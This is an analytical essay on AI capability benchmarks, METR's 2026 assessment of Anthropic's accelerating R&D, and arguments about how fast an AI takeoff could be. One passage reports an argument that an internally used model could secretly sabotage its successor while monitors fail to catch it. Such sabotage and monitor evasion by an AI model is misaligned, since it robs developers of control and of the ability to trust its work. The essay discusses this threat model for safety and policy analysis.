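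Better links between tests would help with some of these problems. Costa's *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital* (2026) treats each version of a benchmark as a separate test. It assumes a new version has begun when more than half of the models' scores change between two dates and the median change is at least one percentage point. Models with results from several periods then connect the versions. GPT-4o, from May 2024, has 17 results spanning 2024 to 2026. Costa also recommends repeatedly testing a fixed panel of open-weight models. Because the models would stay the same, any change in their scores under the same conditions would have to come from the test.

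## Public records compared with data from inside Anthropic

Anthropic is the best case so far for comparing the public record of AI progress with measurements from inside a company. It keeps its own version of the ECI, the AECI, which also covers internal benchmarks and unreleased models. According to the online guide *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, the AECI draws on about 300 models and hundreds of benchmarks, most of them internal. Anthropic combines these results with Epoch AI's public data, but few scores link the two sets. Readers therefore can't compare AECI scores directly with public ECI scores, but they can compare how much each trend has sped up.

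### Mythos Preview in April 2026

Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026. The model scored about 161 on the company's AECI chart, eight points above Opus 4.6, which had come out two months earlier. At the old pace of 15.7 points a year, an eight-point gain would have taken six months. By AI Impacts' formula, Mythos Preview was about four months ahead of the trend, far less than the ten years that count as a moderate discontinuity.

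Anthropic tested whether the pace had changed by fitting one line before a breakpoint and another after it. The two breakpoints it tried gave very different results.

| Breakpoint | AECI points a year before | AECI points a year after | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.5 | 15.5 | 28.8 | 1.86 |
| Opus 4.6 | 15.7 | 67.4 | 4.28 |

The later breakpoint implies faster progress because the same gain has to fit into less time. Suppose Mythos Preview is five points above an old trend of 15.5 points a year. If faster progress began with Opus 4.5, about four and a half months earlier, the pace since then must have been about 29 points a year. If it began with Opus 4.6, the pace must have been about 45 points a year. The estimate of 45 also depends almost entirely on one model.

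Opus 4.7, which Anthropic announced nine days after Mythos Preview, was back on the old trend. So in April it was unclear from the data whether progress had lastingly accelerated or Mythos Preview was one unusually strong model. Anthropic interviewed the people behind the advance and attributed it to human research done without significant help from AI, but it kept the details secret.

Outside estimates put Mythos Preview roughly on the public ECI trend. Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* estimates its score at about 161, and the public trend stood at about 160 that month. Epoch AI had not published its own score for the model. A commenter on Todd's essay points out that the estimate came from the same AECI data, which Naam had converted to the public scale to compare Anthropic's models with those of OpenAI and Google. The two charts gave consistent scores for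 Mythos Preview but compared it with different trends.

Anthropic's trend covered only its own models, while the public record tracks the best models from any developer. Suppose the industry's record rises by 14 points a year, and one company is four points behind. If its next model draws level two months later, the company has gained 6.3 points, which is 2.7 times the usual pace, even though the industry's pace hasn't changed. Todd thinks Anthropic may have caught up in this way, or an unusually large training run may have brought forward some later progress.

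He also suggests that the AECI contains more programming and multi-step tasks, while mathematics has more influence on the top of the public index. This difference can't explain the disagreement in April if both charts used the same data, but it could matter once Epoch AI tests Anthropic's models itself.

Todd also mentions a scaling error. Epoch AI sets the original Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130, but Anthropic apparently gave that value to a later, improved version with the same name. If the improved version belonged at 132 and Anthropic kept GPT-5 at 150, then 18 points on the public scale became 20 on Anthropic's, and a model 10 points above GPT-5 would appear to be about 11 above it. The error makes recent scores look too high, but it multiplies the old and new slopes by the same factor, so their ratio doesn't change.

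In April, Anthropic estimated that doubling its overall progress would require an uplift roughly ten times the fourfold one its staff reported. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* responded that Anthropic should publish the modelling behind this estimate or let outsiders review it privately. A few months later, Anthropic invited METR to examine a much wider range of evidence.

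### Eleven weeks of access

METR worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026 and published its assessment on 5 November. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), about two and a half full-time staff worked on the assessment and held about fifteen interviews. Chan and Huamani (2026) reported in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* that Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public at the time.

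The assessment used most of the kinds of direct data that outsiders lack. METR received figures on pre-training and reinforcement learning, training compute in each domain, headcount and staff use of AI. It also saw benchmark scores for unreleased models, Anthropic's own analyses of how much AI was speeding up the company's work, and forecasts for a future model. Brinsa (2026) adds in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that the access exceeded METR's expectations.

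METR neither requested nor received the unreleased models, so it had to rely on Anthropic's scores for them. Anthropic could also decline individual requests. Midway through, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divided compute between capabilities and safety, before METR had reached any conclusion about this.

METR took no payment, but Anthropic supplied free tokens, which METR used mostly to analyse data. One member of METR's team had discussed a job with Anthropic and declined an offer, and a colleague without that conflict reviewed this person's work. METR also acknowledged that criticising a company's redactions could affect its future access to companies.

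METR dated each model from the day most Anthropic employees could use it. This avoids a problem with release dates, which depend on safety tests and commercial plans as well as on research. It also gives a date to models Anthropic never released. Brinton's *If it's not safe for the public* dates an early version of Mythos Preview on METR's chart to late February, about six weeks before the public announcement in April.

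### The estimated speedup

METR estimated that Anthropic's AECI scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they had from March 2024 to October 2025. *dprkay's Shortform* (dprkay, 2026), a commentary on METR's chart, gives the new pace as about 29 points a year. The earlier period began at almost the same time as the acceleration that Epoch AI found in public data, so the new speedup comes on top of that one.

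The table compares METR's estimates with two by dprkay.

| Analysis | Later pace as a multiple of the earlier pace |
|---|---|
| METR's main analysis | 1.9 (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| METR, with other assumptions | 1.1 to 2.9 |
| METR, with models from all developers | 1.4 |
| dprkay, with a jump at Mythos Preview and a new slope | 1.63 |
| dprkay, with a jump and a ten-week delay before the new slope | 1.69 |

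The interval in METR's main analysis covers only the uncertainty in each model's score, not the uncertainty from the choice of models or the assumed distribution of task difficulty. Changing the assumed distribution produced most of the range from 1.1 to 2.9, and METR said that most of the alternatives fitted the data about equally well, according to Brinsa. This is a practical consequence of Lewis's objection that capability has no natural unit. A value of 1.1 would mean hardly any acceleration, so the benchmark data alone can't establish that Anthropic's pace doubled.

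METR offered two explanations for the lower figure of 1.4. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would make its later progress look faster than it was. Or other developers may tune their models more closely to benchmarks than Anthropic does. The first explanation favours the lower estimate, while the second gives some reason to trust Anthropic's trend more.

dprkay used Claude to redraw METR's chart with different trend lines. A fit with both a jump and a new slope has the same form as the curve that Epoch AI used to separate reasoning models from others. The jump absorbs part of the gain and leaves less for the slope to explain. The ten-week delay allows some time for Mythos Preview to affect research, since staff must learn to use a model and then train another before any benefit appears in the scores. dprkay's own guess is that the pace was about 1.5 times the old rate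 for much of 2026 and only recently reached two. The scores are so uncertain, dprkay adds, that the apparent change could even be noise.

METR warned that Anthropic may have progressed unusually slowly before late 2025, which would exaggerate any later speedup. It also warned that the company's benchmarks were increasingly saturated, which makes the newest models' scores less reliable.

Most of the METR team nevertheless concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as before on well-specified tasks, though METR said it would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. The conclusion also relied on internal evidence that METR couldn't publish. The public calculation is stronger evidence that progress sped up than of how much it sped up, and it covers tasks with a clear measure of success much better than open-ended research.

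### How much of it AI caused

METR's subjective guess was that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the acceleration as of October 2026, which does not mean that AI did 80% of the research. If the pace doubled and AI accounted for 80% of the doubling on a logarithmic scale, AI's contribution alone made progress about 1.7 times as fast (2^0.8). *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) reaches the same figure.

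METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration, but it was much less sure how much AI contributed. Factors other than AI probably played a large part in late 2025. Anthropic's staff had no consensus on AI's share. One researcher told METR that some experiments had not seemed worth running when every idea first needed a day or two of work, and that with AI the staff now tested far more of them. Another thought that hiring was probably the biggest factor. A third preferred a non-AI explanation, which Anthropic redacted.

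The timing makes the estimate harder to assess. The fitted AECI trend has risen at a steady, faster pace since October 2025, yet METR thinks the main cause changed during that year. This is possible if AI's contribution grew as an earlier source of progress ran out. These two changes would have had to offset each other fairly closely to produce a straight line, though a modest bend would be hard to see in scores this uncertain. Cotra says Anthropic redacted METR's reasons for attributing the current pace mostly to AI, so readers can't check the explanation.

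In informal Slack polls that October, Anthropic's staff said on average that the best internal model made them about 12 times as fast at their own work. They voted with emoji reactions, and METR treated the results as very loose evidence. In the spring poll on Mythos Preview, the average was about 4 times. The increase could reflect better models, enthusiasm or a change in the work people had in mind. Cotra thinks doubling the overall pace of progress would require roughly a 12-fold speedup, but an informal poll is a weak basis for calculating that pace.

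METR also judged that AI systems could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training a model entirely on their own. Researchers described early signs that such contributions might come soon. The acceleration so far therefore seems to have come mainly from people working with AI.

### Anthropic's redactions

Anthropic could redact any non-public information from METR's assessment without METR's agreement. METR kept control of its methods and conclusions. It could also disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether METR's findings depended on them. METR published a table of the evidence it could and could not discuss. The withheld items included estimates of algorithmic progress, important intermediate measurements, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. METR said some redactions were hard to describe without revealing the information they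 protected.

Anthropic said it aimed to remove "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". Sam McCandlish, a co-founder who oversees the company's safety policy, accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but argued that the details were commercially sensitive and could show other companies how to go faster. He also said many of METR's conclusions matched his own. METR recorded Anthropic's reason without endorsing it, and said readers would have to rely on METR's judgement "much more than would be ideal".

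The reason for the redactions is plausible for some of the evidence. A forecast for a future model could reveal which methods Anthropic expects to work, and rivals might learn where to invest from just the name of a bottleneck. The reason is less convincing for an overall estimate of algorithmic progress, which could show that Anthropic was going faster without showing how. Without the redacted pages, nobody outside Anthropic can tell how often it could have removed the sensitive details and still left a useful total.

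The redacted evidence may not all support the same conclusion. METR said that much of it had several plausible interpretations, and that both its own researchers and Anthropic's were very uncertain how to combine it. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (RSI stands for recursive self-improvement), takes METR to imply that the full case for acceleration is stronger than the public one. The redactions are a reason to trust the exact figures less, but they don't justify assuming that the true speedup is higher.

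Mowshowitz would like Congress to obtain the full document. A government agency could then check METR's reasoning without giving competitors the same information. This would be similar to the confidential reporting systems that Chan and colleagues propose.

### Two versions of the August risk report

Anthropic had already estimated, in the public version of its August 2026 risk report, that AI was speeding up its research by less than a factor of two, though it was less confident of this than before (Benzinga, 2026).

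METR also received a private version, which was less reassuring. Its central estimate was just below two, according to Brinsa. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but still wrote that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". From figures in the private version, METR calculated that one leading indicator implied a speedup of 1.97. METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative for readers than "less than two".

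The two versions are consistent, since the central estimate of 1.97 is below two and the company had some reason to think the true figure was lower. But the difference between 1.97 and 2 is tiny compared with the uncertainty in any such estimate, and someone who read only the public version could easily have imagined a speedup of 1.3 or 1.5. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, Mowshowitz welcomed the amount of new information in the public version, on the assumption that Anthropic wasn't silently omitting the worst of it.

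The factor of two mattered because Anthropic's safety policy uses it as a threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress". According to Cotra, the version that took effect in July 2026 sets two conditions. Anthropic must observe or expect a rate of improvement in overall capabilities that is twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to AI R&D. The acceleration must also be plausibly attributable to AI that automates the research rather than to faster growth in compute or other inputs.

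Both conditions leave room for disagreement. If AI alone must double the pace, METR's best guess of about 1.7 falls short. If the overall pace must double and AI is plausibly the main cause, METR's estimates roughly meet the requirement. The words "fastest sustained rate" also matter, because Anthropic's average pace between March 2024 and October 2025 was easier to double than the pace of the fastest stretch within that period would have been.

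METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risks from the models it had on 15 July were low, but METR thought it plausible that Anthropic had crossed its early-warning threshold by then. In early November, Anthropic told prospective investors that it "may imminently meet" the threshold for dramatic acceleration. Cotra, who works at METR but did not contribute to the assessment or see the unredacted version, believes that Anthropic has already met it.

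### What the public record missed

The public ECI showed no comparable acceleration. In October, its record was still close to the old trend of about 14 points a year. Nor did the growth rate of METR's public time horizons double. The November update by Kinniment and colleagues gave a doubling time of 3.6 months, no shorter than METR's data had already suggested for 2025.

Unreleased models explain part of the difference. Mowshowitz says that with public models alone, one could argue that Mythos Preview was a single step up and that the pace was the same before and after it. The internal models make that much harder to defend because they continue the steeper trend. The estimated speedup was about 1.7 in an earlier Anthropic system card (the technical document that accompanies a model), and including the most recent internal models raised it to about 1.9.

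That is a small increase compared with the gap between the two indexes. Most of the acceleration on the AECI was visible before METR added the latest internal models, while the public ECI still showed none. So the indexes must differ mainly in which developers and tasks they cover. Anthropic could also have sped up while other developers did not, which would affect the public record only once Anthropic moved clearly ahead.

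The public scores of Claude models suggest that the choice of tasks matters as well. On Epoch AI's scale, the best public Claude model went from 162.5 in June to 166 by 23 October. At 29 points a year, it would have gained almost 11 points in those four and a half months. The comparison is rough, because the two scales may have different units, Fable 5.1 came out some time before Epoch AI reported its score, and the score for Fable 5 was uncertain by plus or minus three points or so. Still, a lead by other developers can't explain slow growth in Claude's own scores. If the AECI gives more weight to the tasks Anthropic cares about most, the company could see an acceleration in its own work that barely shows up in a broader public index.

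Informed outsiders had expected less acceleration. Mowshowitz reports that Greenblatt, whose estimates METR's researchers have used, had forecast that AI would speed up progress by only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026. METR's result did not surprise Mowshowitz, because Anthropic and OpenAI had already been describing a rapid acceleration. In this case, statements by people with access to direct data would have led to a better forecast than the public index, although companies have reasons to exaggerate.

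Brinton used METR's chart to estimate how far the best internal model was ahead of the best public one. The gap averaged about 5 AECI points in a day-by-day comparison from late February to late September. The average was 5.4 when Brinton allowed for a period in which Anthropic had rolled back Fable, and 4.5 under another assumption. Five points are about two months of progress at 29 points a year, and would have been almost four months at the earlier rate.

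If the delay is a constant two months, the public record shows an acceleration two months late. A growing delay can make the acceleration look smaller or hide it entirely. Suppose a company's internal pace doubles while the lag between its internal and public models grows from two months to six over a year. In those twelve months the public would see only eight months of internal progress, so the doubled pace would appear to be only 1.33 times the old one. If the lag grew by six months instead of four, the public record would show no acceleration.

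dprkay's comparison of model families shows how difficult the internal record can be to interpret as well. The smaller Opus models improved by 34.8 points a year in one fit, compared with 27 to 29 for the Mythos models. Both lines can't continue for long, because Opus would soon overtake the larger models. dprkay suggests that Opus may have been catching up by learning from the outputs of Mythos. A family that catches up with a better model from the same company would look as if it had accelerated, much as a company does when it catches up with the industry.

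### Release before internal use

Some people want to close the gap by law. Brinton proposes restricting companies to publicly released models for their own R&D. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has suggested a waiting period, initially 60 to 90 days, before a company may use a newly trained model to develop a more capable one. *Anthropic & OpenAI should release their secret internal models* (Patel, 2026) proposes requiring that the model be in public use for at least 90 days first.

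Under Patel's proposal, companies could not use a model for their own research until the public could use a version of it. Anthropic, for example, could not use Mythos for its research until the public could use Fable. Companies could first add safeguards against weapons development and cyberattacks, and the public version could refuse to help with frontier AI research. Existing disclosure laws require much less, and California requires no public report on a model that only a company's staff use.

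He expects the gap to widen without such a rule. A release takes work on safeguards, interfaces and legal questions, as well as training the model in skills the company's researchers don't need, such as designing slides. As the research becomes more valuable, leading companies will have less reason to spend staff time on a release. They may also fear that a powerful public model would cause a backlash over jobs. Even if the delay stayed at two months, faster progress would increase the difference in capability.

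The most serious objection is that some models may be too dangerous to release, because a determined user might get around the safeguards and obtain help with a biological weapon. Patel replies that a company that cannot control a model in public use should not trust it to build a successor, which he considers a far more dangerous use. The model could secretly sabotage the next generation, and monitors too weak to catch weapons work would probably miss sabotage too.

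This reply is strong when the danger is that a model pursues its own goals, but weaker when the danger comes from the user. A model could be reasonably safe inside a company, which can restrict it to vetted employees, but unsafe after a public release, which also gives access to people who want to do harm. If safeguards for public use took years to develop, Patel's rule would prevent the company from using the model for research in the meantime, including research on making it safer that also helped build the next model.

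The rule would also put any company that followed it alone at a disadvantage. Brinton estimates that Anthropic's staff use a model about two months before the public has one as good. Under Patel's rule, they would have to wait until three months after the release. If release dates stayed the same, each new model would begin to help with research about five months later than it does now. Companies would probably release models sooner to reduce the delay, which could leave less time for safety testing. Patel sees slower progress as an advantage but wants the rule to cover the whole industry. Brinton thinks the United States could still keep its lead over China.

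Public release would make the benchmark record more useful because outsiders could test a model before it affected its developer's research. However, Patel allows for models that refuse to do frontier AI research, which would limit what outsiders could learn. Independent evaluators would need access to a version without those refusals to measure how well the model does this research, the ability that matters most for takeoff.

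## What benchmark trends imply about takeoff

Some researchers argue that AI is unlikely to leap ahead suddenly, because records of past progress are mostly smooth. Others infer from the recent speedup at Anthropic how much AI is already helping its researchers, and this makes an early takeoff look more likely. Both could be right, since progress can be smooth and still very fast.

### The argument against a large jump

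The argument has three premises:

1. Large jumps are rare in technology.
2. Records of AI progress have shown few so far.
3. Nothing about future AI makes it an exception.

If all three are true, a large jump around the arrival of human-level AI is unlikely. AI Impacts defended this conclusion in 2018 but considered the question open.

Sempere's rough rates of 0.1% to 1% a year imply a 1% to 10% chance of a big jump in any given decade. That is well below the chance of a jump at some point in a technology's whole history, and takeoff concerns one particular stretch of that history. We might also expect smooth progress when thousands of people work on the same goal, because they divide it into many smaller problems. If the goal requires solving all of them, a breakthrough on one leaves the others as bottlenecks. If each solution helps separately, no single one adds much to the total.

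However, the historical rates mostly concern jumps equal to at least ten years of progress, and AI moves too fast for that to be a useful threshold. At 15 ECI points a year, a ten-year jump would be 150 points, more than four times the distance from GPT-4 to Claude Fable 5. A two-year jump would be 30 points, almost the distance between those two models. A jump that size would be very surprising, but it would not count as a discontinuity under the ten-year threshold, so we can learn little from the history of technology about how likely it is.

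### Smooth averages and sudden abilities

The largest jump in the combined AI records came with reasoning models and equalled about nine months of progress. Experiments that relate models' scores to their training compute also suggest that general ability improves smoothly. David Owen found in 2024 that one could predict average scores on broad benchmarks across a tenfold increase in compute, but with errors of up to 20 percentage points, which could hide a sizeable jump. The same year, Samir Gadre and colleagues predicted the average error on 17 tasks to within one point from models that used a twentieth of the compute.

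Individual abilities are less predictable. Larger models sometimes suddenly succeed at a task on which smaller ones had made no progress, a pattern known as emergence. On most tasks where researchers have reported emergence, the gain was at most 50 percentage points. Leaps from chance level to over 90% are rare. GPT-3 made one on a set of mathematical word problems, and GPT-4 made one on a test that involved judging whether a bet was sensible, regardless of its outcome. Both leaps followed a roughly tenfold or larger increase in training compute, so models of intermediate size might have scored in between.

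Rylan Schaeffer and colleagues argued in 2023 that the scoring rule creates most apparent cases of emergence. Suppose an answer counts only if all 20 of its symbols are right. A model that gets each symbol right 80% of the time will produce a perfect answer about 1% of the time. At 95% per symbol the figure is 36%, and at 99% it is 82%. Steady improvement per symbol can therefore look like a sudden jump in the share of perfect answers. But users often need the whole answer to be right, so the jump may be what matters to them. It is also easy to find a smoother measure after the jump, but much harder to know beforehand which measure would predict it.

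### Thresholds, spending and self-improvement

Future AI might break the pattern if its effects depend on a threshold. Boats, for example, can improve steadily for centuries before one is suddenly good enough to reach the next island. AI Impacts replies that people who can see a valuable threshold will spend heavily to reach it. If guns became a hundred times more useful once their bullets exceeded 500 metres a second, manufacturers would pay up to nearly a hundred times as much to make one that fast. Bullet speed might jump, but value for money would hardly jump, because the better gun would have a far higher price.

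This reply works for economic value but still allows technical ability to jump. People threatened by a weapon care about what it can do, whatever it cost. The reply also depends on developers knowing where the threshold is, and AI developers may not know this.

Replacing human workers might be such a threshold. AI Impacts doubts it, because people vary widely in skill and machines overtake them on different tasks at different times. People can also use a machine's strengths before it can replace them, as drivers do with satellite navigation. AI Impacts allows an exception for speed, since a human driver can't use a computer's fast reactions if the computer can't steer safely. AI research could work the same way. An agent that plans experiments in seconds saves little time if a person must spend a day approving each plan, and removing the approval step could suddenly speed up the whole process.

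A company could run huge numbers of copies of the first human-level AI, but that is not itself an argument for a jump, because copying would only amplify one that had already happened for some other reason. Any software can be copied this way, and a new audio player can spread to millions of computers without causing a jump because it replaces one that was only slightly worse.

A sudden rise in spending could put one developer ahead, but compute already grows so fast that the lead would be short. Epoch AI estimated that the compute used in the largest training runs grew about fourfold a year from 2010 to 2024. A project with ten times the expected compute would be 20 months ahead of that trend. If software also improves sixfold a year, as Ho and colleagues estimated, effective compute grows 24-fold a year and the lead shrinks to under nine months. Their estimate is very uncertain, with a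 range from no improvement to 50-fold. Few organisations could afford ten times the expected compute, because AI companies already spend billions of dollars.

AI that improves AI is the most serious challenge to the argument. AI Impacts dismissed it in 2018 because feedback loops are common and very rarely come to dominate the world, but said it would reconsider if quantitative models predicted very fast growth. Such models now exist. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion* finds that AI software has probably been improving faster than the research effort behind it has grown. This suggests that fully automated research could accelerate even with a fixed amount of compute. A feedback loop produces acceleration rather than a jump, since each step is only a little faster than the last, so it challenges the idea that takeoff will be slow much more than the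 idea that it will be smooth.

### Which technologies to compare, and which line to extend

The implications for takeoff depend on which technologies we compare AI with. The size of buildings and ships often jumped because someone decided to pay for a huge one, while explosive power jumped with nuclear weapons because of new physics. If AI belongs with technologies that help to improve themselves, there are very few precedents. Computers are perhaps the closest, since engineers use them to design better chips, and computer hardware improved smoothly for decades. But people still did most of the thinking, so we can't tell from that record what happens when machines do it.

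A more radical objection is that knowing how something works is a better guide than any historical comparison. Before 1945, physicists could estimate the energy of a uranium bomb from measured atomic masses, and the trend in conventional explosives would not have helped them. For AI, the best-understood mechanism that could break the trend is the research loop, so the objection is a reason to study that loop directly, but it doesn't show that a jump is likely.

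Critics also say that historians of technology choose the metric and the trend line after seeing the data. If any possible history can be counted as continuous this way, then the claim that progress is continuous predicts nothing.

Forecasters can answer the critics by fixing the measure and the line in advance. Ho and colleagues came close when they extended the capability trend from September 2024. They chose that date because reasoning models were just arriving, which made it the hardest case for a straight line. Their forecast was slightly too low over the following year. The test wasn't fully blind, because they built the capability scale in 2025, partly from later scores. But it shows that a straight line can forecast capability with fairly small error even through a major change in AI methods.

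### A smooth takeoff in under a year

Progress can be smooth relative to inputs, such as compute and research effort, without being steady over time. If AI supplies much of the research effort, the inputs can grow at an accelerating rate. Suppose capability, measured in effective compute, doubles in three months, and each later doubling takes a fixed fraction of the time of the one before. Ten doublings would increase capability about a thousandfold.

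| Time for each doubling, relative to the last | Time for ten doublings |
|---|---|
| 0.7 | 10 months |
| 0.9 | 20 months |
| 1.0 | 30 months |
| 1.1 | 48 months |

None of these paths contains a jump, but on the fastest one, fewer than three of the doublings happen in the first six months and more than seven happen in the next four. Someone who saw only the models from the start, the sixth month and the tenth month would probably think there had been a discontinuity.

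Whether doublings get shorter depends on the returns to research. Ege Erdil and colleagues estimated in 2024 how many times software efficiency doubles when total research effort doubles. If AI does all the research with fixed compute, progress accelerates when this number is above 1. Their estimate for computer chess, where the data are best, was 0.83, with a standard error of 0.15. In computer vision and several other fields the typical estimate was above 1, but not significantly so in the statistical sense. These estimates count research labour as the only input. Experiments also need compute, so the estimates make acceleration look easier than it is.

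*AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) simulates this process with continuous formulas. It focuses on research taste, the skill of choosing experiments and learning from them. Faster coding helps less and less once there isn't enough compute to run all the experiments, so the fastest takeoffs come from AI systems whose taste improves faster than new ideas become harder to find. In other simulations, the acceleration stops and superintelligence is delayed until more compute is available.

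With Eli Lifland's settings, the model gave a 26% chance that going from fully automated coding to superintelligence would take less than a year. He raised this to 30% in his own forecast, mainly because the model leaves out automation of chip production and the wider economy. He put the chance of a takeoff in under three years at 60%. Many of the model's parameters are guesses, and Daniel Kokotajlo, who also helped create it, trusted it less for takeoff than for earlier milestones. Even so, the model shows that takeoff could take less than a year without a discontinuity at any point.

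*Takeoff speeds presentation at Anthropic* describes three factors that could slow takeoff: software improvements become harder to find, companies must train new models from scratch, and experiments are expensive. It concludes that none is decisive and recommends that companies track the pace of software progress as an early warning.

### How soon a doubled trend would show

An early warning is useful only if it arrives while there is still time to act. Suppose a capability record has been rising by 15 points a year, about the recent pace of the public ECI, and the pace suddenly doubles to 30. The record then rises another 1.25 points above its old trend each month. Suppose also that someone measures a new model every month, with a standard error of 3 points per score.

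| Months since the change | Gap from the old line, in points | Estimate of the new pace, in points a year |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2.5 | 30 ± 25 |
| 4 | 5.0 | 30 ± 11 |
| 6 | 7.5 | 30 ± 7 |
| 12 | 15.0 | 30 ± 3 |

The last column gives the expected estimate of the slope, and its standard error, from a line fitted only to scores since the change. After two months, the gap is smaller than the standard error of a single score. The gap takes almost five months to reach 6 points, or twice that error. Even then, a high score could come from one unusually good model. Telling an acceleration from a jump requires measuring the new slope, and the estimate is not clearly above 15 until about the sixth month.

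Detecting a change in trend is harder in practice because the earlier trend is also uncertain and nobody knows in advance when the change will begin. Testing more models helps only if their errors are independent, which they are not if the same benchmarks are too easy or too hard for all of them. Brinton estimates that outsiders also see new models about two months after Anthropic's staff do. In a takeoff lasting one year, outsiders might have clear evidence after eight months.

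In simulations, Ho and colleagues detected a doubling in the rate of progress within two to three months, but their method also raised many false alarms. They fitted two lines to simulated scores and raised an alarm when the second was sufficiently steeper than the first. When there had been no acceleration, the method still raised an alarm 38% of the time on average, and between 14% and 54% depending on the conditions. At that average rate, if there were a one-in-ten chance that progress had doubled in speed and the method always detected a doubling, fewer than one in four alarms would be genuine.

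Noise had the largest effect on detection time, which became about four times as long when noise rose from half the normal level to four times that level. An eightfold acceleration was only slightly quicker to detect than a twofold one. When Ho and colleagues ran the method on real data, they found that progress had become 1.95 times as fast in April 2024, just short of the twofold threshold for an alarm. They recommend using the method alongside other evidence to decide what to investigate further. A company could respond to an alarm by examining its own experiments and staff time, while outsiders mostly have to wait for more models.

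### From faster models back to faster researchers

Cotra reasons in the opposite direction, starting from METR's estimate that Anthropic's models are improving about twice as fast as before. If AI is the cause, she estimates, it must be speeding up the researchers by a factor of about 4 to 9 at first, rising to perhaps 10.

A doubling in the rate at which scores rise means a doubling in the growth rate of effective compute only if scores rise linearly with the logarithm of effective compute. Ho and colleagues found such a relationship between capability and training compute, but they estimated its slope from only three families of Llama models, with four models each. If recent AECI points have been unusually easy to gain, for example because Anthropic tuned its models to the kinds of tasks in the index, growth in effective compute has sped up less than the scores suggest, and the rest of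 the calculation starts from too high a figure.

**Software supplies all the extra growth.** If overall progress becomes *G* times as fast and software used to supply a share *s* of it, software progress must become

1 + (*G* − 1) ÷ *s*

times as fast. For a doubled pace, that is a factor of 2.5 to 3, depending on software's share. Cotra uses a range of 2 to 3 to allow for uncertainty about the speedup and AI's part in it. If training compute had also grown faster than before, software would have had less to explain, but METR was confident that it had not caused the acceleration.

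If labour and experiments matter equally, software progress is proportional to the square root of labour, so a 2 to 3 times speedup in software progress implies a 4 to 9 times speedup in labour. This result depends heavily on the assumption that experiment compute stayed on its old path. The table starts from the case in which software progress triples and changes one assumption at a time.

| Assumption | Labour speedup needed at the start |
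|---|---|
| Overall pace doubles, software supplied half of growth, labour and experiments matter equally | 9 |
| Software supplied two thirds of growth | 6.3 |
| AI alone makes progress 1.7 times as fast | 5.8 |
| AI alone makes progress 1.4 times as fast | 3.2 |
| Labour matters slightly more than experiments (exponent 0.55) | 7.4 |
| Labour matters much less than experiments (exponent 0.3) | 39 |
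| Experiment compute rises above its old path by the same factor as labour | 3 |

METR would not have been surprised by an overall speedup of 1.3 or 3. If AI caused the entire speedup, the same formula gives labour speedups of 2.6 and 25. Inferring the labour speedup this way therefore magnifies any error in the estimate of the overall speedup.

**Ideas get harder to find.** A company that goes faster uses up the easy improvements sooner. Hiring and compute growth used to offset this, but only at the old pace. Suppose that keeping up the old pace required research input to double every year. A company that makes software progress 2.5 times as fast for three months gets four and a half months ahead of its old schedule. Its next problems need about 30% more research input, which takes 1.7 times as much labour if compute stays on its old path. The necessary speedup rises from 6.3 to about 10.5,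 close to Cotra's figure. If the company had a backlog of good ideas it hadn't had time to test, the rise could be much smaller for a while.

Cotra stresses that a tenfold speedup increases output far more than hiring ten times as many staff, because a team of ten doesn't do ten times as much useful work as one person. The speedup is as if each researcher had ten days for every calendar day. She doubts that Anthropic could have achieved this by hiring any number of people. If the acceleration compounds, she writes, a naive extrapolation implies superintelligence within a year.

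She also notes that her figure is close to the 12-fold speedup in Anthropic's staff polls, but her formula allows anything from 2.6 to 25, so most possible poll results would have agreed with it. Under Cotra's square-root rule, Kwa's estimate of about 2.5, derived from code output in the spring, implies that AI was then making overall progress only about 1.3 times as fast. Either AI's contribution grew very quickly over the summer, or one of the two estimates is wrong.

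### More cautious readings

Anthropic might have bought much more compute for experiments. *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* (Tadepalli, 2026) points out that a company whose researchers become faster has a strong incentive to buy more, because otherwise they would lack the compute to test their ideas. METR ruled out faster growth in training compute, but that is a separate input from compute for experiments. Tadepalli uses Greenblatt's rule, with exponents of 0.55 for labour and 0.45 for R&D compute. If both rise by the same factor, labour accounts for 55% of the software speedup on a logarithmic scale. Tadepalli concludes that AI's share of the acceleration falls from METR's 80% to less than half.

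He infers the extra compute from Anthropic's incentives, so the argument depends on a figure that isn't public. If Anthropic bought the compute because AI had made its researchers faster, AI was still an indirect cause. The distinction matters more for the future, because a speedup that needs ever more chips depends on how many a company can obtain, and governments could limit it by restricting R&D compute, a policy Tadepalli's analysis supports.

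Much of METR's evidence also concerns tasks with clear answers, while a researcher's hardest decisions often have no clear answer. However, Lorica notes that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year.

Lifland and colleagues have sharply revised their forecasts in less than three months. Even the most aggressive of their model's earlier forecasts gave less than a 4% chance to an AI-driven speedup of 1.7 by November 2026. They now expect AI that makes human researchers unnecessary to arrive in 2027, unless companies deliberately slow down. Their simpler extrapolations range from July 2027 to mid-2028, but several rely on the METR estimate or on staff reports from Anthropic, so they are not independent confirmations. The model's failure is also a reason for caution about its revised forecasts. When the group kept only simulations that matched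 a speedup of 1.7 in November, the median date was February 2027, but it moved later when they also required a speedup of 1.2 in May.

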